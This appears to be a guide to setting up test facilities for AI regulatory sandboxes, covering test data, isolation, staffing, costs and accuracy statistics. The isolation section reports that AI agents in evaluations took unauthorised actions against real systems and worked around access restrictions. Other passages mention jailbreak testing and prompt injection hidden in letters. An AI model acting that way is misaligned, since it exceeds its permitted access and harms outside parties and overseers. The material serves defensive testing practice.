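| Sandbox Configurator | A common database, views for each profession, and reports | More tests, and proof that all the parts work together |

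The Configurator matches the 11 requirements best in a comparison by Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues. This means little, because they wrote the requirements, built the tool and assigned the ratings. They describe their ratings of the Configurator as conservative, but several are based on the design of features that nobody had yet used in a real project. The comparison leaves out Inspect and Dioptra, as well as commercial products whose workings are not public.

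For the referral tool, HELM or COMPL-AI could show whether the underlying model is generally competent, but neither would detect that the scanner drops pages. The testers could write the main test in Inspect, using the sorted letters, a short program that sends each letter to the tool, and a rule that compares the marks with the specialists' answers. They could store the results in the Configurator's database or an ordinary one. A new facility should probably start with a flexible tool like Inspect and add the regulatory tools when it has several projects to manage.

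### The EUSAiR pilot

The Configurator has had one trial under realistic conditions. EUSAiR, an EU-funded project, ran pilots from October 2025 to April 2026 to try out sandbox procedures. It offered free participation and asked applicants whether they wanted advice or a "digital sandbox", which adds technical tests.

One participant was the Italian start-up whose assistant helps organisations write data protection assessments, which EU law requires for risky uses of personal data. The assistant uses a language model and works in English, French and Italian. The start-up sent a product manager and a developer. EUSAiR supplied legal experts and acted as the authority. The Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology, where most of the Configurator's developers work, provided a technical tester.

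The tester used StrongReject, a public benchmark of jailbreaks, to check the assistant's resistance to malicious prompts. Jailbreaks are requests designed to make a model break its rules. The developers wrote the second test for this project to measure how well the assistant did its main job.

In the first StrongReject run, a "non-trivial proportion" of the attacks on the assistant succeeded, according to Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues. The start-up added safeguards while still in the sandbox, and the assistant resisted attacks better in a later run. The legal experts' view of the remaining risk went into the report, which EUSAiR attached to its official exit report.

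The developers published no figures, so it is hard to tell whether the safeguards stopped most of the attacks that had worked at first or only a few. The start-up also knew which benchmark the tester was using, so the safeguards may work better on those attacks than on new ones. The developers give no results for the test of the assistant's main job.

The pilot used the database, the results screen and the report generator, which all worked without changes. The tester ran both tests outside the execution engine and imported the results. Nobody used the questionnaire that produces the system's profile, and the software recorded no audit log. An authority could therefore not use the Configurator to check whether anyone had altered a result between the test and the report, and allowing this check is the main reason to have a tamper-evident log.

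The engineering, law and data protection experts also interpreted the same results differently, and better software would not have resolved their differences.

### Keeping the test data secret

If the referral tool runs on the company's servers, the test letters are no longer secret once the tool has read them. The company could save the letters, have its own doctors sort them and tune the next version to get them right. It might also train on them by accident, if it routinely trains on whatever customers send. Later scores are hard to trust if the letters have leaked, so the facility has to decide who holds them before the first run.

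Testers can run the tool where the company can't see what it reads, such as on the facility's computers or inside the hospital. If this is impossible, a contract can forbid the company from keeping the letters, but the testers can't easily check that the company complies, so they should treat every letter they have sent as unusable in later tests.

The testers can also divide the letters into three sets. The company gets a practice set to check that the connection works and the tool can read the files. The testers keep a sealed set for the official test and a reserve set in case the company fixes a fault and asks for a retest. Each set needs a similar mix of easy and hard letters, which means collecting far more letters than one test requires.

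The reference answers need stricter protection than the letters. The scoring software needs them but the tool does not, so the testers should keep them on a different machine from the tool. This matters most when the tool can open files by itself, because it might find the answers and copy them.

Before the test, the facility can also calculate a fingerprint of the sealed set and give it to the authority. If someone later removes the dozen letters that the tool got wrong, the fingerprint will no longer match. The authority can check this without holding the letters.

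The letters are also medical records, and a letter about a rare disease in a small village may identify the patient even with names and addresses removed. Invented letters avoid this problem and are useful for checking the equipment, but they tend to be tidier than real ones. For the official test, the facility needs real letters, a legal basis for using them and a date for deleting them.

### Testing on the provider's premises

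If the data cannot leave a building, testers have to run the test software there. The Configurator's developers package the software in containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, so that testers can install it on the provider's own machines. But the public catalogue is so far only a website. An organisation cannot add a confidential test to it without publishing the test, and has to wait for the planned local version.

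Testing on site protects the patients' data but can weaken the test, because the provider's staff may control the machines, see the sealed letters or restart a run that is going badly. The hospital is a better place to test the referral tool than the company's office, because it already holds the letters and the company's staff have no reason to be there. The testers could bring their own computer for the scoring software and the reference answers. They should also record fingerprints of the tool's files before and after the test, to confirm that nobody changed the tool.

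### Computing power, and whether to build or borrow

The equipment a facility needs depends mostly on where the model runs. If the company or its supplier runs it, the facility needs only an ordinary server to send letters and store the answers. The number of requests can still be large. Testing 1,000 letters in four versions (a clean copy, a crooked scan and two new forms), with five runs per version, takes 20,000 requests. At five seconds per request, one after another, the test takes about 28 hours, so testers usually send many letters at the same time.

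Running the model itself takes much more. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes of memory for the weights alone. Many specialised AI chips hold less than this, so the facility would need several working together. Testers can store the weights less precisely to fit the model on one chip, but they would then be testing a slightly different model from the one the hospital will use.

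Few authorities need to own such machines. Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues note that a regulator can manage alone if a project involves only legal guidance, but must hire or subcontract technical experts if the project includes tests. In the EU, the authority can send a project to the Testing and Experimentation Facility for its sector. It can also turn to the AI Factories, centres built around Europe's public supercomputers that offer computing power and services for particular industries. Article 58 requires sandboxes to direct providers to such services where relevant.

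A barn robot is best tested in a Testing and Experimentation Facility, while an AI Factory is more useful for large runs on a model whose weights the testers have. Neither is necessarily prepared to store secret medical letters or prevent a company from accessing them. Supercomputer users also often have to wait.

It is probably most practical for a new facility to borrow computing power and keep in-house what its independence depends on: the sealed test data, the results database, the logs and enough expertise to notice when a borrowed laboratory has made a mistake. Borrowing is also cheaper, at least until the facility has a steady stream of projects.

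### Isolating the system under test

Several incidents in 2026 showed that a test can go badly wrong when the system can reach the outside world. They involved AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It left internet access on so that they could download tools, and switched off some safety filters to see what the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, though AISI found no resulting harm. The agents used the internet access they had been given and did not break out of the test environment. AISI had judged the risk of allowing this access acceptable for weaker models and did not review the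 decision quickly enough as the models improved.

In other cases, testers thought they had closed the connection. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that an outside evaluator had mistakenly left internet access open while telling the models they had none. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) counts four incidents in which Claude accessed real systems without permission. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, in which Claude submitted a form on a real website or worked around access restrictions. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but it cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

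Sandboxes should therefore have no internet access by default. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators who run hacking tests on its unreleased models to allow only a connection to the model itself, and to check this before every evaluation. Testers can put copies of any software an agent needs to download on a local server, and build imitations of any websites it needs. Imitations are less realistic, which matters for some tests. AISI now plans finer controls on what agents can reach, and expects testers to justify internet access. Open access is no longer standard in its hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

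Systems that send messages or change records need dummy accounts. If the company later lets the referral tool book appointments, the testers should give it an imitation calendar, invented patients and a mailbox that delivers nothing outside the facility. They should also avoid names already in use. In one of the incidents at Anthropic's outside evaluator, the invented target had the same name as a real website. Internet addresses ending in ".test" avoid this problem because internet standards bodies have reserved that ending for testing.

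Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, should stay outside the enclosure where possible. The system under test can send its requests to a relay, a small program on another machine that adds the key and forwards them to the one permitted address. The system can then use the model without having access to the key. If the system needs a password, the testers should create a new one for each run and cancel it afterwards. They should also wipe the environment between runs. In AISI's tests, one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them.

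Testers should tell an agent explicitly what it may and may not do. Anthropic recommends an instruction such as "do not access the internet" over a statement such as "you have no internet access". If that statement is false, the model may treat real websites as part of the simulation. Testers should also make sure the task has a permitted solution, because an agent given an impossible task tends to look for forbidden ones. These precautions make bad behaviour less likely, but the isolation has to hold even if the agent ignores its instructions.

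Logs should record both what the system reports doing and what actually crosses the network, and the system should not be able to edit either record. A facility that also records each run's network settings at the start can find the affected runs much faster after an incident. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and missed a group of runs that had also had internet access. After finding a fourth incident in that group, it searched roughly 481 million records, using an automatic filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no further cases as serious.

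A person or program also has to watch the logs during the run. The unauthorised actions at AISI began on 25 July, but its general security monitoring didn't raise an alert until 28 July. Staff then ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test itself, and is now introducing one that can block an action as it happens.

A facility should write its stop procedure before the first test and rehearse it. It could be as short as this:

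1. The monitor or the person on duty cuts the network connection and ends the run.
2. Staff stop every other run with the same setup and cancel its credentials.
3. They keep the machines and logs unchanged for the investigation.
4. They tell the provider, the competent authority and anyone affected outside.
5. They restart only after finding the cause and testing the repair.

The person on duty must be allowed to take the first step without asking anyone, even if it ruins a week's work. The authority can also suspend testing under Article 57, but that legal decision takes far longer than pulling a cable. It can do so when it finds significant risks that nobody can effectively reduce, and it must then inform the AI Office.

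### Securing the facility itself

A test facility holds material worth stealing, including unreleased products, model weights, patients' letters and descriptions of unfixed vulnerabilities. Ciarravano and Seferi, in *Cybersecurity Of and Through Regulatory Sandboxes*, therefore distinguish the security of the sandbox from the security tests run in it. They also point out that early-stage products often have immature defences, so an intruder can get in through a product under test.

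They find no established way to check whether an authority has the resources and procedures to keep a sandbox secure. A provider that hands over its model weights has to trust the facility or ask for evidence, such as an outside security audit. The security measures should match the project. If the project consists only of advice, the authority mainly has to protect documents. For virtual tests, it also has to protect computers and networks, and for tests in real-world conditions, the safety of the people involved.

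The test software can supply only part of this protection. The Configurator restricts what each user can see and protects the connections between its components, but the facility still has to separate its networks, install updates, manage staff accounts and watch for intruders. The facility should also give each project its own storage and keys, so that someone who breaks into one project does not reach the others.

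Test results need protection as well. If a hidden instruction in a letter makes the referral tool mark the letter urgent, anyone who reads the record of that test can learn how to jump the hospital's queue. Until the company has fixed the flaw, only the people working on it should be able to open that record.

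## Staff, skills and cost

Testing the referral tool takes little more than an ordinary server, so most of the money goes on people. The work requires engineering, statistics, security, medicine and law, and very few people are skilled in all five. A facility has to decide which specialists to employ, which to share with other bodies and which to hire for a single project.

### Seven roles

| Role | Work on the referral tool | What goes wrong without it | Arrangement |
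|---|---|---|---|
| Test engineer | Connects the tool, runs the tests and keeps the logs | A lost connection counts as a "routine" mark, and the tool looks worse than it is | Permanent |
| Statistician | Works out how many letters the test needs and how certain the result is | The test has too few urgent letters to tell a good tool from a mediocre one | Shared |
| Security tester | Hides instructions in letters | The team tries only published attacks, which the company has already blocked | Shared or hired per project |
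| Expert in the field of use | Sorts letters to produce the reference answers | Testers score the tool against wrong answers | Hired per project |
| Human-factors researcher | Studies how clerks use the marks | The report counts the clerk as a safeguard that nobody has tested | Shared |
| Data protection and product lawyer | Finds a legal basis for using the letters and establishes which product rules apply | The letters arrive late or never | Shared with the authority |
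| Quality manager | Checks that staff follow the procedures and keep records | Nobody can say later which version of the tool passed | Permanent |

A German trial suggests that the lawyer is hard to do without. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project* describes a simulated sandbox in which three public bodies worked with two medical-device companies for about five months. They did no technical testing because both products were at an early stage and neither company had test data that it could legally use.

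One person can fill two roles in a small facility, as long as the quality manager does not check tests they ran themselves. The field expert has to change with the product, since a doctor who knows how to sort referral letters cannot help test a barn robot.

### What the law and the laboratory standard require

Article 70(3) of the AI Act requires each competent authority to have enough staff "permanently available" with certain expertise. The list covers AI technologies, data and computing, personal data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. Member states must review these needs every year. The article gives no headcount and doesn't mention statistics or human factors, so an authority could meet the requirements and still be unable to judge whether 100 letters are enough for a test. The requirement for permanent availability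 matters more, because an authority can hire extra specialists but can't rely on contractors for everything on the list.

Article 70(3) applies to authorities. For the laboratory itself, the usual yardstick is ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for organisations that test or calibrate things, from drinking water to crash helmets. The AI Act does not require sandboxes to follow it. Three of its demands matter most here:

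- **Competence.** The laboratory has to define the education, training and skills needed for each job that affects results, keep records of them, and authorise particular people for particular tasks. A good programmer would not automatically be allowed to run the security test.
- **Method validation.** The laboratory has to show that a method is fit for its purpose if it invented the method or uses a standard one outside its intended scope. For the hidden-instruction test, staff could build one version of the tool with a known weakness and another without it, and check that the test tells them apart.
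- **Impartiality.** The laboratory must keep looking for anything that could bias its work, including commercial and financial pressure, and show how it removes or reduces the problem. It may still accept money from the company whose product it tests.

An accreditation body can check a laboratory against the standard, but accreditation covers only the tests on a stated list. AI testers change their methods often, and each significant change requires more validation. A new facility should probably follow the standard from the start and seek accreditation only for a few tests it repeats often.

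### How much expertise an authority needs of its own

Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, argues that whether national sandboxes are useful will depend largely on their capacity. Staff need a combination of technical, legal and fundamental-rights knowledge to work on complicated products, and experience in finance shows that hands-on supervision takes a lot of time. If staff don't understand the technology, companies lose trust in the sandbox. Because participation is voluntary, they can then go to another country's sandbox or avoid sandboxes altogether.

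The argument is convincing, though it rests mainly on legal analysis and on the record of financial sandboxes. Past experience of running a sandbox is a modest advantage at best. In June 2025, most of the countries with concrete plans had already run a sandbox for financial technology, but so had half of the 16 countries without detailed public plans, by Ahern's count.

The German pilot reached a slightly different conclusion. Its final report calls technical AI expertise essential, with the kind depending on how the sandbox is set up, but it describes the core resource as an up-to-date overview of which authority is responsible for what, which other sandboxes exist and which experts to call. Bundesnetzagentur's press release, *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (2026), adds that sorting projects by their stage of development helps authorities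 bring in legal, sector and technical expertise where it is needed.

Knowing whom to call may be enough for a sandbox that mostly gives legal guidance, but it is not enough for one that tests products. A pilot without any technical tests could hardly have shown how much more product testing requires.

Small countries could share staff, because the AI Act allows joint sandboxes. In 2025, Ahern found no sign that any country was planning one, and few encouraging precedents in finance. The European Parliamentary Research Service warns that some national authorities may have far more resources than others, which could tempt providers to pick the least demanding sandbox.

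### What existing bodies spend

Spain was the first EU country to open a sandbox under the AI Act. *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación* (2024), the plan for its AI supervision agency, AESIA, provided for 23 staff at first and 41 from 2024, with about €2.5 million a year for staff and another €2.5 million for everything else. The unit responsible for sandboxes was to start with a head, one technical specialist and a secretary. The largest non-staff item was €1.17 million for studies and technical work bought from outside the agency. *Alberto Gago, new director of the Spanish Agency for Artificial Intelligence Supervision* (2025), published by Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation in December 2025, forecast 55 staff by the following quarter.

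Ministerio de Hacienda's *Autorizada la modificación de los límites de gasto* (2026), published in August, lists separate spending limits for Spain's sandbox of €567,180 to set it up and run it in 2027 and €960,000 in 2028. These limits apply to future contracts and agreements, so they exclude the agency's own salaries. The same list includes €135,000 in 2027 for an agreement on testing in real-world conditions, and €1 million for administrative support.

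Germany's estimates are higher. Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the bill to implement the AI Act, estimates that the Bundesnetzagentur needs 33.2 specialist posts and 9.8 support posts. Staff, equipment and overheads cost about €6.2 million a year. IT systems, the sandbox and a link to the EU's database cost a further €6.3 million a year, plus €3 million at the start, and the bill does not give a separate figure for each. The federal cybersecurity office needs another 13 posts. Parliament's version of the bill became law on 22 July 2026, according to Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

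These posts cover far more than testing, including market surveillance and complaints. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, doubts that just over 60 extra staff can handle all the new duties unless the authorities themselves use AI extensively. Recruitment also started late. In February 2026, the government told parliament that it could not yet say what qualifications the AI Act staff would have (Bundesregierung, *Zu den Aufsichts- und Kontrollmandaten der Bundesnetzagentur im Bereich der Digitalpolitik*, 2026). At that time, 34 of the agency's 3,033 full-time equivalents worked on supervision under the AI Act and the EU's law on online platforms combined.

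The EU's testing facilities are larger but more spread out. TEF-Health, the one for health care, has 52 partners in nine countries and a five-year term that began in January 2023, according to Health Data Hub's *TEF-Health*. At €40 million to €60 million per facility, an equal split would give each partner only about €150,000 to €230,000 a year, enough for one or two posts. So a company testing a product there depends on the few people at one partner who know that kind of product.

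Testing frontier models requires more money. In April 2023, Britain announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became AISI. According to Euronews' *¿Quién vigila la IA en EE.UU.?* (2026), the EU has been strengthening its AI Office with 125 employees, while the US government's AI safety centre has no head and has stopped publishing reports. A facility that depends on one government's support can lose its expertise much faster than it built it.

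Demand is also hard to predict. Spain received 44 applications for its first 12 sandbox places. In Germany, companies and authorities sent 55 enquiries to the Bundesnetzagentur's AI help desk in roughly its first six months, and only one was about sandboxes. A country that hires a full team before it knows the demand may pay specialists who have too little work.

### The price of running the model

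Testers pay the model's supplier for the text the model reads and writes, so the bill depends on how much it writes. In April 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis reported spending about $2,770 to run seven benchmarks on OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering. The same tests cost about $110 for GPT-4o, which answers directly.

Agents cost more per task because they take many steps. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton-led project, spent about $40,000 in 2025 on 21,730 agent runs with nine models and nine benchmarks, an average of $1.84 per run. Prices for a given level of ability have since fallen, but newer agents work on longer tasks, so a facility should measure the cost of a few trial runs before it sets a budget.

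The referral tool is cheap by comparison. At an invented price of two cents each, the 20,000 requests in the earlier example would cost €400. The same number of agent runs would cost almost $37,000 at the leaderboard's average cost per run.

### An invented budget

If a facility carries out ten assessments a year and each takes 60 person-days, it needs 600 person-days, or three full-time posts at 200 working days each. The German bill provides a realistic cost per post. Dividing its €6.2 million for staff, equipment and overheads by the 33.2 specialist posts gives about €188,000, rounded here to €190,000.

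The facility also needs a head, a quality manager and an engineer who maintains and secures the equipment, however many projects it runs. For each assessment, two specialists each sort 1,000 letters or similar items. At three minutes per item, this takes 100 hours in total and costs €10,000 at €100 an hour. Using the model costs another €2,000, which covers 1,000 agent runs at €2 each.

| Item | Calculation | Cost per year (invented) |
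|---|---|---|
| Assessment work | 3 posts × €190,000 | €570,000 |
| Fixed posts | 3 posts × €190,000 | €570,000 |
| Expert labels | 10 × €10,000 | €100,000 |
| Model use | 10 × €2,000 | €20,000 |
| **Total** | | **€1,260,000** |

Each assessment therefore costs €126,000, more than twice the €57,000 cost of the 60 person-days alone. If the facility completes only five assessments and keeps all six employees, the cost rises to €240,000 per assessment.

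Three changes to the test plan would raise the bill considerably:

- **More urgent cases.** Only one referral letter in ten is urgent, so 1,000 letters contain about 100 urgent ones. If the statistician wants 400, the specialists have to read about 4,000 letters. With the same increase in every project, labels cost €400,000 a year instead of €100,000.
- **Repeated agent runs.** An agent may succeed once and fail the next time. Running every task ten times raises the cost of model use from €20,000 to €200,000.
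- **Repeated runs with free text.** Software can compare the referral tool's marks with the same reference answers however often the tool runs. If the tool wrote summaries instead, specialists would have to read every version. Five runs on 1,000 letters, with two readers each, take 500 hours and cost €50,000 per project.

Free text is therefore the most expensive to test thoroughly. A facility can use another language model to grade the answers first and have specialists check a sample, but it then needs evidence that the model's grades match the specialists'.

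### Who should employ the testers

The work adds up to three posts, but three people may not be able to do it because it needs six kinds of expertise. Apart from labelling, the 60 days for each project might consist of 25 for the test engineer, 10 for the security tester, 8 for the statistician, 7 for the human-factors researcher, 6 for the lawyer and 4 for the field expert. At ten projects a year, only the engineering would fill a full-time job, while the statistician would work 80 days.

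At an invented rate of €1,200 a day, a contractor is cheaper than an employee for less than about 158 days' work a year. Hiring the statistician for 80 days costs €96,000, about half the cost of a post. If the facility employs engineers for their 250 days and uses contractors for the other jobs, the assessment work costs about €657,000. This is about €87,000 more than in the table, which is based on three employees who could do all six jobs between them.

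Contractors bring skills that a small facility doesn't need full time, but they take what they learn with them when they leave. A framework contract with a few universities or laboratories reduces this loss because the same people come back. Many contractors also work for the companies whose products they may later test. The facility can require them to declare their clients, and it can exclude anyone who has recently worked for the provider of the system being tested or a close competitor.

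Having the provider pay for testing eases the pressure on tight public budgets. Well-resourced companies may prefer it too, as Ahern points out, because private firms offer similar testing without exposing the product to a regulator. But a tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, and the provider, which already influences which tests are run, can drop a strict tester without telling anybody. An honest tester may still produce good evidence, so an authority need not reject such results, but it should ask for the raw records and repeat some of the tests itself.

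The source of the money matters less than who chooses the tester and who receives the report. A large provider could pay a fixed fee to the authority. The authority would then choose the tester, pay them regardless of the result and receive the full report at the same time as the provider. Small companies can't be the main source of income, because the AI Act lets them use sandboxes for free, apart from exceptional costs. At TEF-Health, small firms can get some services at a discount or free, but applicants must have received no more than €300,000 in state aid over the previous three financial years. If the full price of an assessment counted as aid, two assessments at the hypothetical price of €126,000 would use up most of that limit.

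Most new facilities probably do best with a small permanent team of engineers and a quality manager, with at least one person who knows enough statistics to question a contractor's figures. The authority should hire the other specialists itself. For the referral tool, these include the doctors who sort the test letters, who should come from a hospital that is not buying the tool.

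## Measuring accuracy

To meet its main pass mark, the referral tool needs a sensitivity whose 95% confidence interval starts at 90% or higher. The testers find out in five steps whether it does:

1. They draw a test set from the operating conditions, which here means letters like those the hospital receives.
2. They ask specialists for a reference answer to each letter.
3. They choose measures that reflect the harm an error can do, and fix them in the test plan.
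4. They run the tool and calculate how uncertain the result is.
5. They compare the result with the pass mark.

The invented test set contains 2,000 letters, of which 200 are urgent. The tool finds 186 of the urgent letters and wrongly marks 90 of the 1,800 routine ones as urgent.

### Drawing the test set

The hospital wants to know how the tool will do on next year's letters. Those don't exist yet, so the closest substitute is a random sample of last year's. The first 2,000 letters in the archive might come from a single season and a few large clinics, and staff who pick letters by hand tend to pick clear ones. Crooked scans and letters with a missing page should stay in the sample, because the hospital receives those too. The testers have to remove any letters that the company used to build the tool.

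Only one letter in ten is urgent, so the testers could collect extra urgent letters by taking half of the letters that clerks marked urgent in the past and a tenth of the rest. Taking the extra letters only from those marked urgent would leave out the urgent letters that clerks missed, which are probably the hardest. The testers would then count each letter not marked urgent five times as heavily, which corrects the imbalance but makes uncertainty more complicated to calculate.

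The plan also needs a rule for letters that get no mark. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. On one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 kept reaching its output limit and never gave a valid answer, which counted as a failure. The same rule suits the referral tool, because an urgent letter without a mark is not in the urgent queue. If the facility's network caused the missing mark, the testers should run the letter again.

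### Getting the reference answers

Two specialists sort every letter separately, without seeing the tool's mark, because it could sway them. They need a written definition of "urgent", such as "a specialist should see this patient within two weeks". Otherwise the testers may measure disagreement about what "urgent" means.

Suppose that both specialists call 170 letters urgent and 1,770 routine, and that each calls another 30 urgent that the other calls routine. They agree on 1,940 of 2,000 letters, or 97%. This sounds better than it is, because two people who each marked a random tenth of the letters urgent would agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

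kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.97 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.83, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Researchers usually regard 0.83 as very good. Even so, the specialists disagree on 60 of the 230 letters that at least one of them called urgent.

A third specialist then judges the 60 disputed letters and finds 30 of them urgent, which brings the total to 200. If each of the first two specialists had marked 15 of those 30 as urgent, each found 185 of the 200 urgent letters, one fewer than the tool. A pass mark of 99% would therefore have required the tool to agree with the panel far more often than a single specialist does. Testers can find this out with a small trial before anyone sets the pass mark.

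The patient's eventual diagnosis, taken from hospital records, is another kind of reference answer. It is less a matter of opinion, but it doesn't quite measure urgency, because a letter that describes alarming symptoms is urgent even if the scan later finds nothing.

### Sensitivity, specificity, precision and calibration

The results fit in a small table:

| | Truly urgent | Truly routine | Total |
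|---|---|---|---|
| Marked urgent | 186 | 90 | 276 |
| Marked routine | 14 | 1,710 | 1,724 |
| Total | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

The tool classifies 186 urgent and 1,710 routine letters correctly, so its overall accuracy is 94.8%. A program that answered "routine" every time would score 90% without finding a single urgent letter. Overall accuracy is a poor measure whenever one kind of case is rare, so the testers need to measure missed urgent letters and routine letters wrongly marked urgent separately.

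| Measure | Formula | Result | When it matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | urgent letters marked urgent / all urgent letters | 186 / 200 = 93% | A miss does serious harm |
| Specificity | routine letters marked routine / all routine letters | 1,710 / 1,800 = 95% | False alarms use up scarce time |
| Precision | urgent letters marked urgent / all letters marked urgent | 186 / 276 = 67% | People have to act on every alarm |

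A specificity of 95% still means nine false alarms per working day at this hospital.

Precision depends on how common urgent letters are, so a result from one hospital may not hold at another. Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 letters, only 100 of them urgent. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the tool would find 93 of the urgent letters and raise 495 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 67% to 16%, and staff would probably soon stop taking its alarms seriously.

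Many tools calculate a score and mark a letter urgent if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The company has to set the threshold before the official test, because otherwise it could choose the one that happens to suit the test letters.

If the tool shows the score to the clerk as a probability, the testers should also check its *calibration*, which is how well stated probabilities match what happens. Of the letters to which a well-calibrated tool gives an 80% chance of being urgent, about 80% are urgent. To measure calibration, testers sort the letters into groups with similar scores and calculate:

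calibration error = sum over all groups of (letters in group / all letters) × |average stated probability − share truly urgent|

If 100 letters have scores of about 80% and only 60 are urgent, that group has a gap of 20 percentage points. Calibration matters when people use the probability itself, for instance to decide which letter to open first. Calibration is not enough on its own, because 10% of this hospital's letters are urgent, so a tool that gave every letter a 10% chance would be perfectly calibrated without separating urgent letters from the rest.

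Systems that predict a quantity, such as a waiting time in days, need different measures. A common one is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predictions and the true values.

### Calculating the uncertainty

If the testers had drawn a different 200 urgent letters, the tool might have found 181 or 190 of them. How much this matters depends on which kind of accuracy they want to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in it. The hospital needs to know generalized accuracy because it will use the tool on new letters. The confidence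 interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it includes the variation from which questions happened to be drawn. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

For a share such as sensitivity, the Wilson interval is a good choice. It contains every true value that could plausibly have produced the observed result:

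[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.93 and n = 200, the interval runs from 88.6% to 95.8%. Only the urgent letters count towards n, so the 1,800 routine ones don't narrow the interval.

The lower end of the interval is below 90%, so the tool does not meet the pass mark. Its true sensitivity may still be above 90%, and the best single estimate remains 93%, but the test was too small to rule out a value below 90%. If the tool found urgent letters at the same rate in a test with 400 of them, the interval would run from 90.1% to 95.1% and the tool would pass.

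But a statistician would not plan the next test with exactly 400. Even if the tool's true sensitivity is 93%, it will do slightly worse than that in almost half of all tests. The formula gives the following chances:

| Urgent letters in the test | Most the tool may miss and still pass | Chance of passing if its true sensitivity is 93% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 16% |
| 200 | 11 | 25% |
| 400 | 28 | 55% |
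| 700 | 54 | 79% |

The company had only a one-in-four chance from the start, and the testers could have told it this before anyone sorted a letter. A test with 700 urgent letters would be much fairer to the company, but the specialists would have to read about 7,000 letters, which would cost €70,000 at the rates in the invented budget.

The testers also have to decide the number of letters in advance. If they add 50 letters at a time and stop as soon as the interval is entirely above 90%, they give a mediocre tool many chances to pass by luck. For a retest, they should use the reserve set, with its size also fixed in advance.

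### When the tool makes no mistakes

Software can pass a test without failures and still fail in use. Suppose the scanning software loses no pages in 300 letters. If it lost pages from a share q of all letters, the chance of seeing no failure in n letters would be (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. With 95% confidence, the software loses pages from at most 3/300, or 1%, of letters, which could still be 500 letters a year at the hospital.

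The rule is most useful for small groups. If the test set includes 30 urgent letters about children and the tool finds them all, it could still miss one in ten such letters. To show that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 cases, the testers need about 3,000 cases without that failure. The rule assumes that the cases are a random sample, so it does not apply to deliberate attacks, where attackers look for cases that fail.

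### Errors in the reference answers

The calculations so far assume that the specialists' answers are correct. In the physics test, Chandra and colleagues first counted several correct answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, the model's final score was 49 out of 50. Each wrong reference answer had lowered its score by two percentage points.

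*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found many errors in six widely used physics benchmarks. Physicists reviewed cases in which a model had apparently failed and sorted them into mistakes by the model, mistakes in the grading, and faulty questions or reference answers. On the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and exams, they attributed only 4 of 152 cases to the model. Questions written by experts had problems too. In a benchmark on condensed matter theory, the reviewers repaired 29 of 50 questions and dropped one, after which GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61% to 87%.

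For four of the six benchmarks, the physicists looked only at questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had counted as wrong, so these results do not mean that graders are wrong 97% of the time. This method finds undeserved failures efficiently, but it cannot find undeserved passes, where the model's answer and the reference answer contain the same mistake.

A test facility faces the same problem on a smaller scale. The company will naturally ask the specialists to recheck the 14 urgent letters its tool missed. If they decide that three of these were routine, the tool has found 186 of 197 urgent letters. The lower end of the interval rises to 90.3%, and the tool passes. But nobody has looked for urgent letters that both the specialists and the tool called routine, and finding some could lower the score again.

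The remedy is to mix the missed letters with a random sample of the others and have specialists reread them all without knowing which is which. The test plan should describe this check, and the testers should carry it out even if the company is happy with its result. This check will matter more as AI systems improve, because when a strong system disagrees with one expert, the disagreement is weaker evidence that the system is wrong.

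### Scoring free text

A mark of "urgent" or "routine" is easy to score, but if the company adds a feature that summarises each letter for the clerk, someone has to judge whether each summary is good. Human graders agree more often on specific questions, such as "Does the summary mention the weight loss?", than on a general mark from 1 to 5. Two people should grade at least a sample independently, so that the testers can calculate kappa for the graders as well.

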